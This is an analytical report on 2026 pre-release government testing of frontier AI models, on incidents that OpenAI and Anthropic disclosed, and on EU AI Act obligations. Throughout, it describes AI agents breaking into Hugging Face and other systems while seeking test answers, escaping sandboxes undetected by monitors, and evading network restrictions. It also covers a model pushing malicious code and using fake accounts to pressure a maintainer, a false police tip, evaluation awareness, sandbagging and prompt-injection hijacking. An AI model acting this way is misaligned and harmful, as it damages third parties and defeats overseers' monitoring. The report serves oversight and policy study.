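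The true delay could be shorter than thirteen days, because OpenAI may have needed more time before a public launch anyway. In June, it had judged its safeguards sufficient only for the preview, though it may have limited that judgement to the preview because that was the release it was making. The delay could also be longer, if OpenAI had already moved the date during its talks with officials. Pietro Schirano, who heads a company that tested GPT-5.6 early, wrote on launch day that he had been using it for months.

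The effect of disclosure is just as unclear. Officials learned about GPT-5.6's abilities partly because OpenAI showed them, and without those previews they might not have asked for limits. The month of previews may also be why they needed only two more weeks. If they had first learned of the model's abilities after launch, they might have withdrawn it, as they did Fable 5. Or disclosure may have made little difference, because officials would have limited any model this capable in June. Axios' source came close to saying this: "This is what's happening with models of that caliber."

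Fable 5 doesn't help to choose between these explanations, because Anthropic had also told officials about its release in advance. GPT-5.5 doesn't help either, because it came out in April, before the executive order and the export controls. The launch date OpenAI had set internally before the early June meetings and the dates when CAISI began and finished its tests would be better evidence, but none of these dates is public.

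## Government testing before release in the United States and Britain

OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 gave CAISI time to run more tests before the public launch. CAISI, like UK AISI, depends on developers for access.

### Agreements and powers

CAISI works through agreements with individual developers. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before public release and keep testing them afterwards. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, added that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI plan. Those partnerships, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from 2024. The five developers do not include Meta, although Tom's Hardware concludes that every major American developer now takes part.

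By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to its announcement as reported by MeriTalk. UK AISI, which Britain set up in 2023, reports that it studied more than 30 systems in about two years. The figures can't be compared directly, because CAISI counts evaluations, and one model may go through several.

Neither body can block a release by itself. CAISI's agreements are voluntary, and the June executive order has the director of the NSA decide which models are covered. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which forced Fable 5 offline in June and lifted its controls after CAISI tested the new safeguards. A developer that gets a bad result from CAISI has to consider how the rest of the department might use it.

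UK AISI is a research organisation within Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and as of autumn 2026 British law gave it no right to test models. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, described its access as voluntary in late September. When Anthropic did not give it Claude Mythos 5.1 that month, the institute had no power to demand the model. Its influence comes from the quality of its findings and from developers wanting to show that their models have been independently tested.

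### What the testers get and what they measure

Testers need different versions of a model to measure what it can do and to check whether its safeguards hold. Developers often give CAISI a model with its safeguards reduced or removed so that it can measure the model's abilities, according to ExecutiveGov. This shows roughly what an attacker could do after stealing the weights or finding a very good jailbreak. UK AISI gets similar access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the cyber safeguards used on Fable 5 were off when the institute tested Mythos 5 in July. Internet access was on, which was then standard in the institute's cyber tests but no longer is.

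UK AISI tests cyber ability on simulated networks called cyber ranges. In April, Mythos Preview finished the 32-step range in three of ten attempts and never finished the industrial range, "Cooling Tower". The institute then tested a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in its development. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that this version finished the 32-step range in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The Decoder notes that Anthropic's partners had this newer version.

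The difference between six successes and three could be chance, but no model had finished Cooling Tower before. If a government tests an early checkpoint to save time, it may approve a weaker model than the one customers get. Waiting for the final version makes a delayed launch more likely, because the developer has less work left to do while the test runs.

Biology is harder to test because nobody can ask a model to make a dangerous virus and see whether it works. Testers instead measure parts of the task, for example by asking a model why a laboratory procedure failed and comparing its answer with those of trained scientists. A good score shows that the model has useful knowledge, but a person would still need materials and practical skill to cause harm. Biology results are therefore less direct evidence of danger than a completed attack on a simulated network.

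UK AISI tests how models behave in situations where they could act against the people they work for. In one set of tests, models played research agents inside AI companies in 297 scenarios, which varied the purpose and method of the research and whether it threatened the model's continued operation. The models had to complete each task without human help. Other models graded their actions, and people reviewed the grades. AISI warns that the results should be interpreted cautiously, partly because the scenarios cover only some kinds of misaligned behaviour.

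The institute's staff test safeguards by trying to break them and recording how long it takes. Between two generations of models, the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours. They could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. Time is a useful measure because safeguards that take an expert a day to break will stop more people than those that take ten minutes.

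Both bodies give their findings to the developer, which decides what to fix, as OpenAI did with the jailbreaks that UK AISI found in GPT-5.6. The developer also decides whether to launch with the problems that remain.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI's most detailed public evaluations are of Chinese models that anyone can download. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The comparison used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built with other agencies and universities.

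In a test of agent hijacking, the evaluators gave a model an ordinary task, such as handling email, and hid a malicious instruction in the material it had to read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow the hidden instruction than agents built on the American frontier models. When the evaluators used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

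These differences are large and probably reflect real weaknesses in DeepSeek's training. But CAISI needed no agreement with DeepSeek to find them, and the models were already public, so the evaluation could not have affected their release dates. It is weak evidence of what CAISI does when an American developer brings it an unreleased model. CAISI has since published a report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, but NIST has not committed to a schedule for publishing evaluations of individual frontier developers, according to Doolpa (2026).

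### UK AISI's sandbox test

UK AISI has published more about models it tested before release. On 2 December 2026 it reported on monitorability, which is how easily other systems can catch a model doing something it should not. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that the results come from the institute's pre-deployment testing and that some properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than they expected.

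In one experiment, the researchers had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. A monitor watched the model's actions but could not read its written reasoning. An attempt succeeded if the model got out without setting off an alarm.

The highest success rates came from the weakest sandbox. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper. Earlier models had stayed below 15%. The newest model tested, which the institute calls DERWENT without naming its developer, reached 32%. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

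The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (45% of the remaining 36%). The 16% figure is the better guide to how often Mythos 5.2 would escape when told to, while the 45% figure is better for cases where a user has bypassed its refusals or the model has decided on its own to escape.

### The request to test in the United States first

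In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices that had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

Anthropic appears to have complied with the request. It released Mythos 5.1 only to a group of American organisations and said it was working with the government to add partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September. Neither company confirmed the link.

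A senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. This reason is serious because a model that finds unknown flaws in software can find them in the software that American agencies use. Each additional group with an unrestricted copy could also leak it or lose control of it.

The official's second reason was that the developers are American and that Washington had followed the same policy with "every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with the summer's tests. UK AISI tested Fable 5 before its launch on 9 June and GPT-5.6 before its general release on 9 July, and nobody reported that the institute had to wait for American officials to finish. If there was an unwritten order of testing, it still left the institute time to attack the safeguards of both models.

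The request doesn't seem to have delayed any launch, but it led to some models coming out without a British test. Two governments can test at the same time, as they seem to have done with GPT-5.6, or one after the other. If the second has to wait and the developer keeps its launch date, the second can't test before release. UK AISI could still use a public model after launch, as any customer can, but its findings would come too late to change the safeguards the model launched with.

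The public also lost information. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 included UK AISI's results but not CAISI's. If only CAISI tests a model before release, outsiders may learn nothing from the government's tests.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, so developers could again share models with Britain before release. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond, according to a Reuters account of the report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The December paper is good evidence that the reversal was real, at least for Anthropic, because UK AISI had a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which came out in November.

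### Releases from August to early December

| Model | Release | Government testing known to have come first | Change of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | By late September; Mythos 5.1 for US organisations only | UK AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 | None reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Probably UK AISI | OpenAI slowed development in August; length unknown |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not UK AISI | None reported |
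| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 12 October | None reported | None reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 13 October | Possibly UK AISI | Months late, with no reported link to testing |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | UK AISI, for Mythos 5.2 | None reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | By 17 November | None reported | None reported |

The table lists Astra as "probably" because its results appear in UK AISI's December report, which draws on pre-deployment testing, but the news account does not date Astra's test. The evidence for Gemini 4 is weaker because the same account quotes a line from the model's reasoning without making clear whether the institute or Google recorded it.

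The table has no column for CAISI because there is no public record of which of these models it tested. The official's remark about "every new frontier model" suggests that American officials looked at most of them. The framework finished in August allows a review of up to 30 days, but neither the government nor the developers have said which of these models went through one.

The length of the tests is just as unclear, and a rough upper limit can be estimated only for Mythos 5.2. If UK AISI had to wait for the reversal reported on 11 October, it had the model for at most about four weeks before the November release. It may have had longer, because the administration may have changed its mind some time before the Telegraph found out.

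On 30 September, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Gemini 4 would be "rolling out soon". Mills (2026) reports in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* that Google first gave it to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Thirteen days later, Kavukcuoglu announced access for developers, businesses and consumers. The gap was as long as the one for GPT-5.6, but nobody has reported that officials asked for it, and Google had promised no earlier date.

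Gemini 4 followed months of delays and a leadership shakeup at Google's DeepMind laboratory, according to Reuters, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The delays probably had more to do with Google's own difficulties than with any government. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent testing of the model for cyberattacks, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

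The clearest timing changes in this period were OpenAI's decisions to slow Astra and hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company gave its own reasons for both. There is no public evidence that a test by CAISI or UK AISI moved any of the dates in the table, though a developer may have allowed time for a test in its plans.

### When a model suspects a test

A safety test is meant to show how a model will behave with real users. If the model suspects that it is being tested, it may behave better than usual, or deliberately do worse on a task to hide an ability. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of runs in one of UK AISI's tests before release, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 wrote in its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem, that the evaluators were reading that text.

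If a model suspects it is being tested, reassuring results such as a refusal or a failed attack become doubtful, because the model might act differently outside a test. Suspicion weakens other results much less. A model that breaks into a test network has the ability to do so, whatever it believed, and bad behaviour is still informative because the model had a reason to behave well.

Suppose testers run a scenario 100 times and see no bad behaviour, but in 96 of the runs the model considered whether it was being tested. Only the other four show how it behaves when it doesn't consider this. A model that misbehaved in one in ten such cases would still pass all four about two-thirds of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Those four runs are also unlikely to be typical, because something about them kept the model from becoming suspicious.

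The other 96 runs may still have some value, although this example assumes the worst case, in which they have none. A model can wonder whether it is in a test, decide that it can't tell, and act as it would anyway, which is roughly what Anthropic asks Claude to do. The 96% therefore measures how often the thought came up, and its effect on behaviour could range from none to large.

Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring the effect. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for signs that it believed it was in a test and that this belief shaped a real choice. They found such signs in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, in direction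 or in size. The objection is fair, because the safety results would stand if suspicion made Mythos 5.2 slightly more polite, but not if it stopped the model from attacking something.

After UK AISI's July incident, the institute and Anthropic both examined newer Claude models and found that they behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree on whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' suspicion that they were being tested. The cause matters for a release decision because an improvement from better training should carry over to real use, but one that depends on suspicion of a test might not.

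Testers can make their scenarios more realistic. UK AISI built a tool that extends Petri, an open-source testing framework, to imitate a coding agent at work inside an AI company. AISI found that models considered the possibility of a test much less often with this tool than with Petri alone. But the institute did this work before Mythos 5.2 existed, and a more capable model may notice details that earlier ones missed. Tests built from records of real work by a developer's own staff would be harder to tell from ordinary use. OpenAI took a step in this direction when it had GPT-5.6 continue records of internal coding work.

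Another answer is to rely less on tests and watch models more closely after release, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that this is getting harder too. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, and it did so without writing any working. The best earlier model managed problems that would take about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning will miss whatever the model can work out without writing it down. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote much less reasoning once they knew that a monitor was watching.

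The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially against behaviour that is hard to hide or that requires long reasoning. It sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Governments that want more certainty before a release may ask for more days of testing. The extra days help testers find jailbreaks and measure abilities, but they reveal much less about a model's behaviour if it suspects a test in nearly every run.

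## Incidents disclosed by OpenAI and Anthropic, and what they delayed

A model may behave better in situations that look like tests, so its unplanned actions on real systems are useful evidence of its behavior. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed such actions in 2026. Most happened while the companies or outside testers were training or testing a model, often with reduced safeguards, and nobody had intended the model to reach those systems.

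In the table, "found" means that the developer or the tester had recognised what had happened.

| Incident | Happened | Found | Disclosed | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: an agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal | June | By September | To Australian authorities and the public in September | No reported change to a release |
| OpenAI: models broke into Hugging Face | From 10 July | 20 July, after an alert the day before | To Hugging Face and the public by 21 July | OpenAI shelved the main model involved and paused some training |
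| OpenAI: a model in training contacted an outside chatbot | 20 September | Within 15 minutes | To the public by 27 September | OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October |
| Anthropic: Claude hacked three organisations during tests | By July | By July | To the public in July | No reported change to a release |
| Anthropic: Mythos 5 acted against a real software project in a UK AISI test | July | By August | To the public by August, in detail in October | UK AISI stopped leaving internet access on as standard |
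| Anthropic: Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police | July | About two months later | To the public in October | Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations |

### Warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in one day after discovering it. But the first signs had appeared about eight weeks earlier, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). During training runs in May and June, some agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) found ways to reach the internet and leave each other messages, although OpenAI had enabled neither. An OpenAI team noticed this in late May.

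On 4 July the agents' activity disabled a shared internal service, and the security team opened an incident the next day. The leaders handling the incident did not know about the agents' messages. They had the service repaired, and cybersecurity testing resumed. Within a week agents had entered Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face made the first public report on 16 July, when it announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI worked out four days later that its own models were responsible. The agents had run commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They had also used accounts on four other services. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

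The agents were looking for answers to a test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Agents that could not solve a task kept trying, and some tried increasingly risky methods. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that earlier training may have reinforced this behavior by rewarding agents that got results in unintended ways. Other agents noticed what was happening and refused to take part.

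OpenAI had monitors that read a model's reasoning but was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

These dates overlap with the government's review of GPT-5.6, described earlier. OpenAI opened its security incident on 5 July, two days before a source said the administration had approved the model. The model went on general release on 9 July, and the attack on Hugging Face started the next day. There is no report that officials knew about the sightings in May or the outage in July. OpenAI's leaders had not yet connected these events, so the company may have had little to tell officials.

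The break-in would have mattered to the review, because GPT-5.6 Sol took part in it. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) named Sol alongside a more capable, unreleased model. A week later it added that "no models planned for upcoming release" were involved in exploiting Hugging Face. Both statements can be true, because Sol was already on sale, but a reader of the second could easily conclude that no product was involved. According to the August report, which is clearer, the unreleased research model did most of the damage, while Sol agents repeated one of the attacks and copied private test data into a public dataset.

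### The two-week pause in August

OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting that work resume. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

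That pause lasted two weeks. When OpenAI announced it on 18 August, many other tasks were still waiting for better isolation, and the company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was on hold with no restart date. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer products continued.

The Hugging Face incident was only one reason for the pause. OpenAI had also decided on 7 August that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. The company does not say how much each reason contributed.

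Some of the effects are permanent. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* predicts that customers will wait longer for new agents because of the changes. This is plausible, but the first wait was not long. Astra came out 16 days after the announcement.

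### A small incident and a wider pause in September

The incident of 20 September did far less harm. An agent in training was supposed to research a question using a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the restrictions and asked a public chatbot instead.

The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). A month earlier, OpenAI had told staff to pause any activity that set off a top-level alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If this alert was at the top level, staff stopped the run about two hours late.

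OpenAI then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools. This was broader than the step it took in August after a model asked a chatbot a question. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet".

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. The aviation and nuclear power industries use safety cases. OpenAI's argument here had at least two premises: that the model could not reach the internet, and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The incident disproved the first premise and supported the second. Other training runs relied on the same network restrictions, so OpenAI could no longer justify those runs either, even though the harm was trivial.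 This is a sensible way to use a safety case, because a company should stop before serious damage occurs.

The pause ended on 1 October. News reports usually date it from 20 September, which would make it 11 days long, but OpenAI at first stopped only the affected training run and decided to pause the rest "subsequently", so the general pause was probably a little shorter. The model that contacted the chatbot was set back further, because OpenAI decided to abandon that training run and start a new one.

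OpenAI disclosed several other cases in the same week. Agents had used developers' keys they found online to get Census Bureau data, and one internal model had published a researcher's access token while trying to cheat on a mathematical task. The Medicare case, which TechSpot also describes, happened in June, but Australian authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen individual patients' records.

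In a separate report, the research group Transluce linked OpenAI's agents to a failed attempt to break into a US Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed the link.

### Reviews before staff use and before release

On 28 September, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to write safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. Aircraft engineers have decades of data on how metal fails, but no comparable data exists for a model still in training.

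OpenAI also changed how it trains its models. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported the move to offline training on 23 October. OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new barriers, and the models found new paths to the internet, according to the company's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. This is a good reason to repeat such tests, and a reason to doubt that any barrier will hold for long against a stronger model.

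A central system can now halt research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that a model's output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That is down from two and a half hours, but it excludes the time people take to decide. OpenAI now stops a job automatically in the most obvious case, when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, brings these rules together. A Japanese news site gives a detailed account of it in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model passes through three stages, and a safety review of both the model and its safeguards comes before each move to the next:

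1. **Research.** The model stays in isolation, and OpenAI relies mainly on that isolation and on monitoring. It does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm at this stage. Research can also involve much larger groups of agents than a customer would use. In one case 10,000 of them worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in mathematics.
2. **Staff use.** Employees use the model for real work, so it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before this, OpenAI tests whether the model evades restrictions and how easy it is to monitor.
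3. **Release.** OpenAI carries out more tests, publishes a system card and brings in outside testers for its most capable models. It also goes back over the alerts that the model set off during staff use.

If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI can stop training or decide against a release. Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose an incident. If people disagree, the company's Safety Advisory Group decides whether to disclose it.

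The review before staff use is the most useful addition. Kwon and Casper point out that most legal duties begin when outsiders get access, so this review covers a period that governments can barely see. But the reviewers all work for or oversee the company that wants to use the model. The policy doesn't require anyone outside to agree with them, and an employee who loses an argument over disclosure cannot appeal further under it.

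### Anthropic's incidents from July to October

In August, Anthropic suggested that it did not need a pause like OpenAI's because its safeguards prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This did not fit well with the company's disclosure in July that Claude agents had got out of a test environment and hacked three organisations. Meta has disclosed a similar case, according to eWeek, so the problem is not limited to OpenAI and Anthropic.

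In UK AISI's July test, which ran with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its October assessment.

UK AISI replayed the scenario to check whether the model had attacked because it thought the project was part of the exercise. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which the institute published in October 2026, reports that telling the model its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks. When the researchers asked the model separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful. It seems to have known that the action was wrong and taken it anyway, so teaching it more about what counts as harm would probably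 not have been enough.

OpenAI's models also had trouble in outside tests. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* cites 19 instances in which UK AISI found Mythos or GPT-5.6 Sol attempting attacks. On 29 July the testing firm Irregular told OpenAI about another case, in which the firm had accidentally left a test connected to the internet. The models had been instructed to attack a fictional target whose name matched a real web domain. Ignorance is a much stronger excuse in that case, because the testers had told the models that they were offline.

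Anthropic made its largest disclosure on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

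The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the case, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times. Anthropic had not yet noticed the false tip when it expressed confidence in its safeguards in August.

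The false tip was much less serious than the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic's claim in August was about behaviour serious enough to need a pause. The police still had reason to complain, because detectives might have spent time on the tip if the site's filter had let it through.

Government reviews concentrate on the most capable models, so they would probably have missed one as small as Haiku 4.5.

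In most of these cases, noticing the incident took the longest. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in a day after making the connection, but it had missed the significance of what its staff saw in May. State laws in California and New York give developers only days to report certain incidents, but such deadlines do little when nobody has noticed the incident. Better monitoring would help more. It would also lead to more reports, so a developer that discloses many incidents may just be monitoring more closely than its competitors.

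### Did any authority hold back a model?

There is no public evidence that an authority delayed, refused or withdrew a model because of these reports. The clearest case is GPT-5.6 Sol, which stayed on sale after OpenAI disclosed that the model had helped to attack another company. Within weeks of the disclosure, US agencies could use GPT-5.6 too. Five weeks before the disclosure, the Commerce Department had forced Fable 5 offline over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor.

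The government had some reasons for treating the two cases differently. A hole in Fable 5's safeguards affected the version customers used, while OpenAI's models were running inside the company with reduced safeguards when they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in that kind of test could fall more than 100-fold with the setup it uses for ChatGPT.

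Even a 100-fold reduction in the rate of attacks is not enough by itself to show that a widely used product is safe, because customers may run far more tasks than the company runs internally. Suppose a model attacks something it shouldn't in one of every 1,000 internal tasks, and the public version does so in one of every 100,000. If the company runs 10,000 tasks and its customers run a million, it should expect ten attacks from each group of tasks. The true figure for customers is probably much lower, since few of them give a model nearly impossible hacking problems.

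Authorities responded in other ways. Axios reports that the Alabama attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August and that other states' attorneys general also approached the company. The Senate opened an investigation. These inquiries could lead to penalties or new laws, but none of them delayed a release.

The government also lacked a suitable tool. The classified threshold in the June order is based on cyber ability, so a record of unwanted behaviour does not make a model "covered". Export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners, so they would have been an odd response to an American company's unreleased model breaking into another company. UK AISI had observed Mythos 5's conduct directly but had no power to stop its use.

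Officials may have applied pressure in private, as they did with their GPT-5.6 request in June. But that request reached the press almost immediately, and a similar one over these incidents would probably have leaked too.

### Pauses in training and delays in release

A pause in training delays a release only if the model needs the lost days to be ready on time. If a model needs two more weeks of reinforcement learning and its launch materials will take a month, training can stop for two weeks without delaying the release. A pause just before launch, or one that stops the tests the model needs for approval, can delay the release by as long as the pause lasts.

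| Measure | Length | Releases around it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
| OpenAI pauses training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Up to 11 days, ending on 1 October | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September; GPT-6.1 Astra held back |
| Anthropic suspends live internet access in internal evaluations | From October | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November |

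The August pause may have delayed Astra, since it applied to the latest models OpenAI meant to release. If Astra was among them and its schedule had no slack, the pause delayed it by about two weeks, plus any time needed to restart. OpenAI was also preparing stronger protections for Astra at the time, which could have delayed the launch even if training had never stopped.

The September pause shows the difference between training and release more clearly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days after the incident that led to the pause. Those models had presumably finished training by then, so a problem in the research clusters did not affect them.

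GPT-6.1 Astra is the release most likely to have been delayed by an incident. OpenAI held it back in late September, when the company had stopped evaluating its most capable models, and an untested model can't pass a release review. But OpenAI's stated reason was that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which suggests a weakness in the model itself. In either case, the decision was OpenAI's, and no authority is known to have asked for the delay.

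Anthropic released two new models a month after its October disclosure, with no reported delay. In November, it announced a six-week postponement of the start of pre-training for a later model.

Taking tests offline may also affect future releases, because the companies may learn less about how their models would behave on the internet. A stored copy of the web can't fully reproduce the real one, since its forms don't work and its pages never change. A capable model may notice this and suspect it is being tested. Both companies still have good reasons to keep untested models off the internet.

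### How Anthropic made the case for Mythos 5.2

When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, it had to explain why a successor to Mythos 5 was safe enough to use. It rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low, based partly on tests in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened to see whether a model would exploit the gaps. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

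The figure for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released in September, was 3.3%. The argument for release was therefore that the new model was about twelve times less likely than Mythos 5 to do the kind of thing that had gone wrong in July, and no more likely than a model already on the market.

This evidence is relevant because the test measures what a model does when it has an opportunity, and several of the year's incidents began with an unintended opportunity. The comparison with Opus 5.5 is weaker than it looks because Mythos is Anthropic's more capable line and could do more damage on the rare occasions when it did cross a boundary. In UK AISI's sandbox test, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in roughly 16% of all runs when the researchers told it to try, so a low rate of unprompted attempts matters more than it would for a model less likely to succeed.

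The larger doubt is whether Mythos 5.2 behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. Its outputs raised this possibility more often than those of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic accepts that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Suppose Mythos 5.2 is no better than Mythos 5 and would cross the boundary in 39% of scenarios if it never suspected it was being tested. Suspicion would have to prevent about 92% of those violations to bring the rate down to 3.1%. That is possible in principle, since the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one of UK AISI's tests. But Anthropic's audit found signs that a belief about being tested had shaped a real choice in only 43% of transcripts. If suspicion had prevented every violation in 43% of scenarios and none in the others, the rate would have fallen only to about 22%.

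On these numbers, suspicion explains less than half of the improvement, and the rest is probably real. The estimate combines figures from different tests and assumes that suspicion is equally common in all scenarios, but it may be more common in the ones that matter, because credentials left lying around look like a trap. Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty by reporting the 3.1% figure separately for runs with and without signs of suspicion.

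No authority had to accept the argument before the launch. UK AISI had tested the model by then but published its sandbox results on 2 December, more than three weeks after the release. An authority with the power to refuse the release would have faced a difficult choice, because holding back Mythos 5.2 would not have affected Mythos 5, and the new model was probably safer for any organisation still using the older one.

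## The European Union: a safety report due before a model enters the market

The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to submit a safety argument like Anthropic's for Mythos 5.2 to an authority in writing, normally by the day the model enters the European market. Developers can launch the model before the authority has read the argument.

The duty comes from the 2024 AI Act, and a voluntary Code of Practice supplies most of the detail. The responsible authority is the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

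### Which models the Act covers

The strictest rules for model developers apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm across the EU market. The law presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, according to the text in force on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing a thousand trillion operations a second, would pass that threshold in about 12 days.

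A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model trained with fewer operations. The Commission may need to do so more often as better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing.

The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan their computing well in advance, so they usually know before training ends that they will pass it. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its main pre-training run. This supports Kwon and Casper's reading that the Act covers some activity before release.

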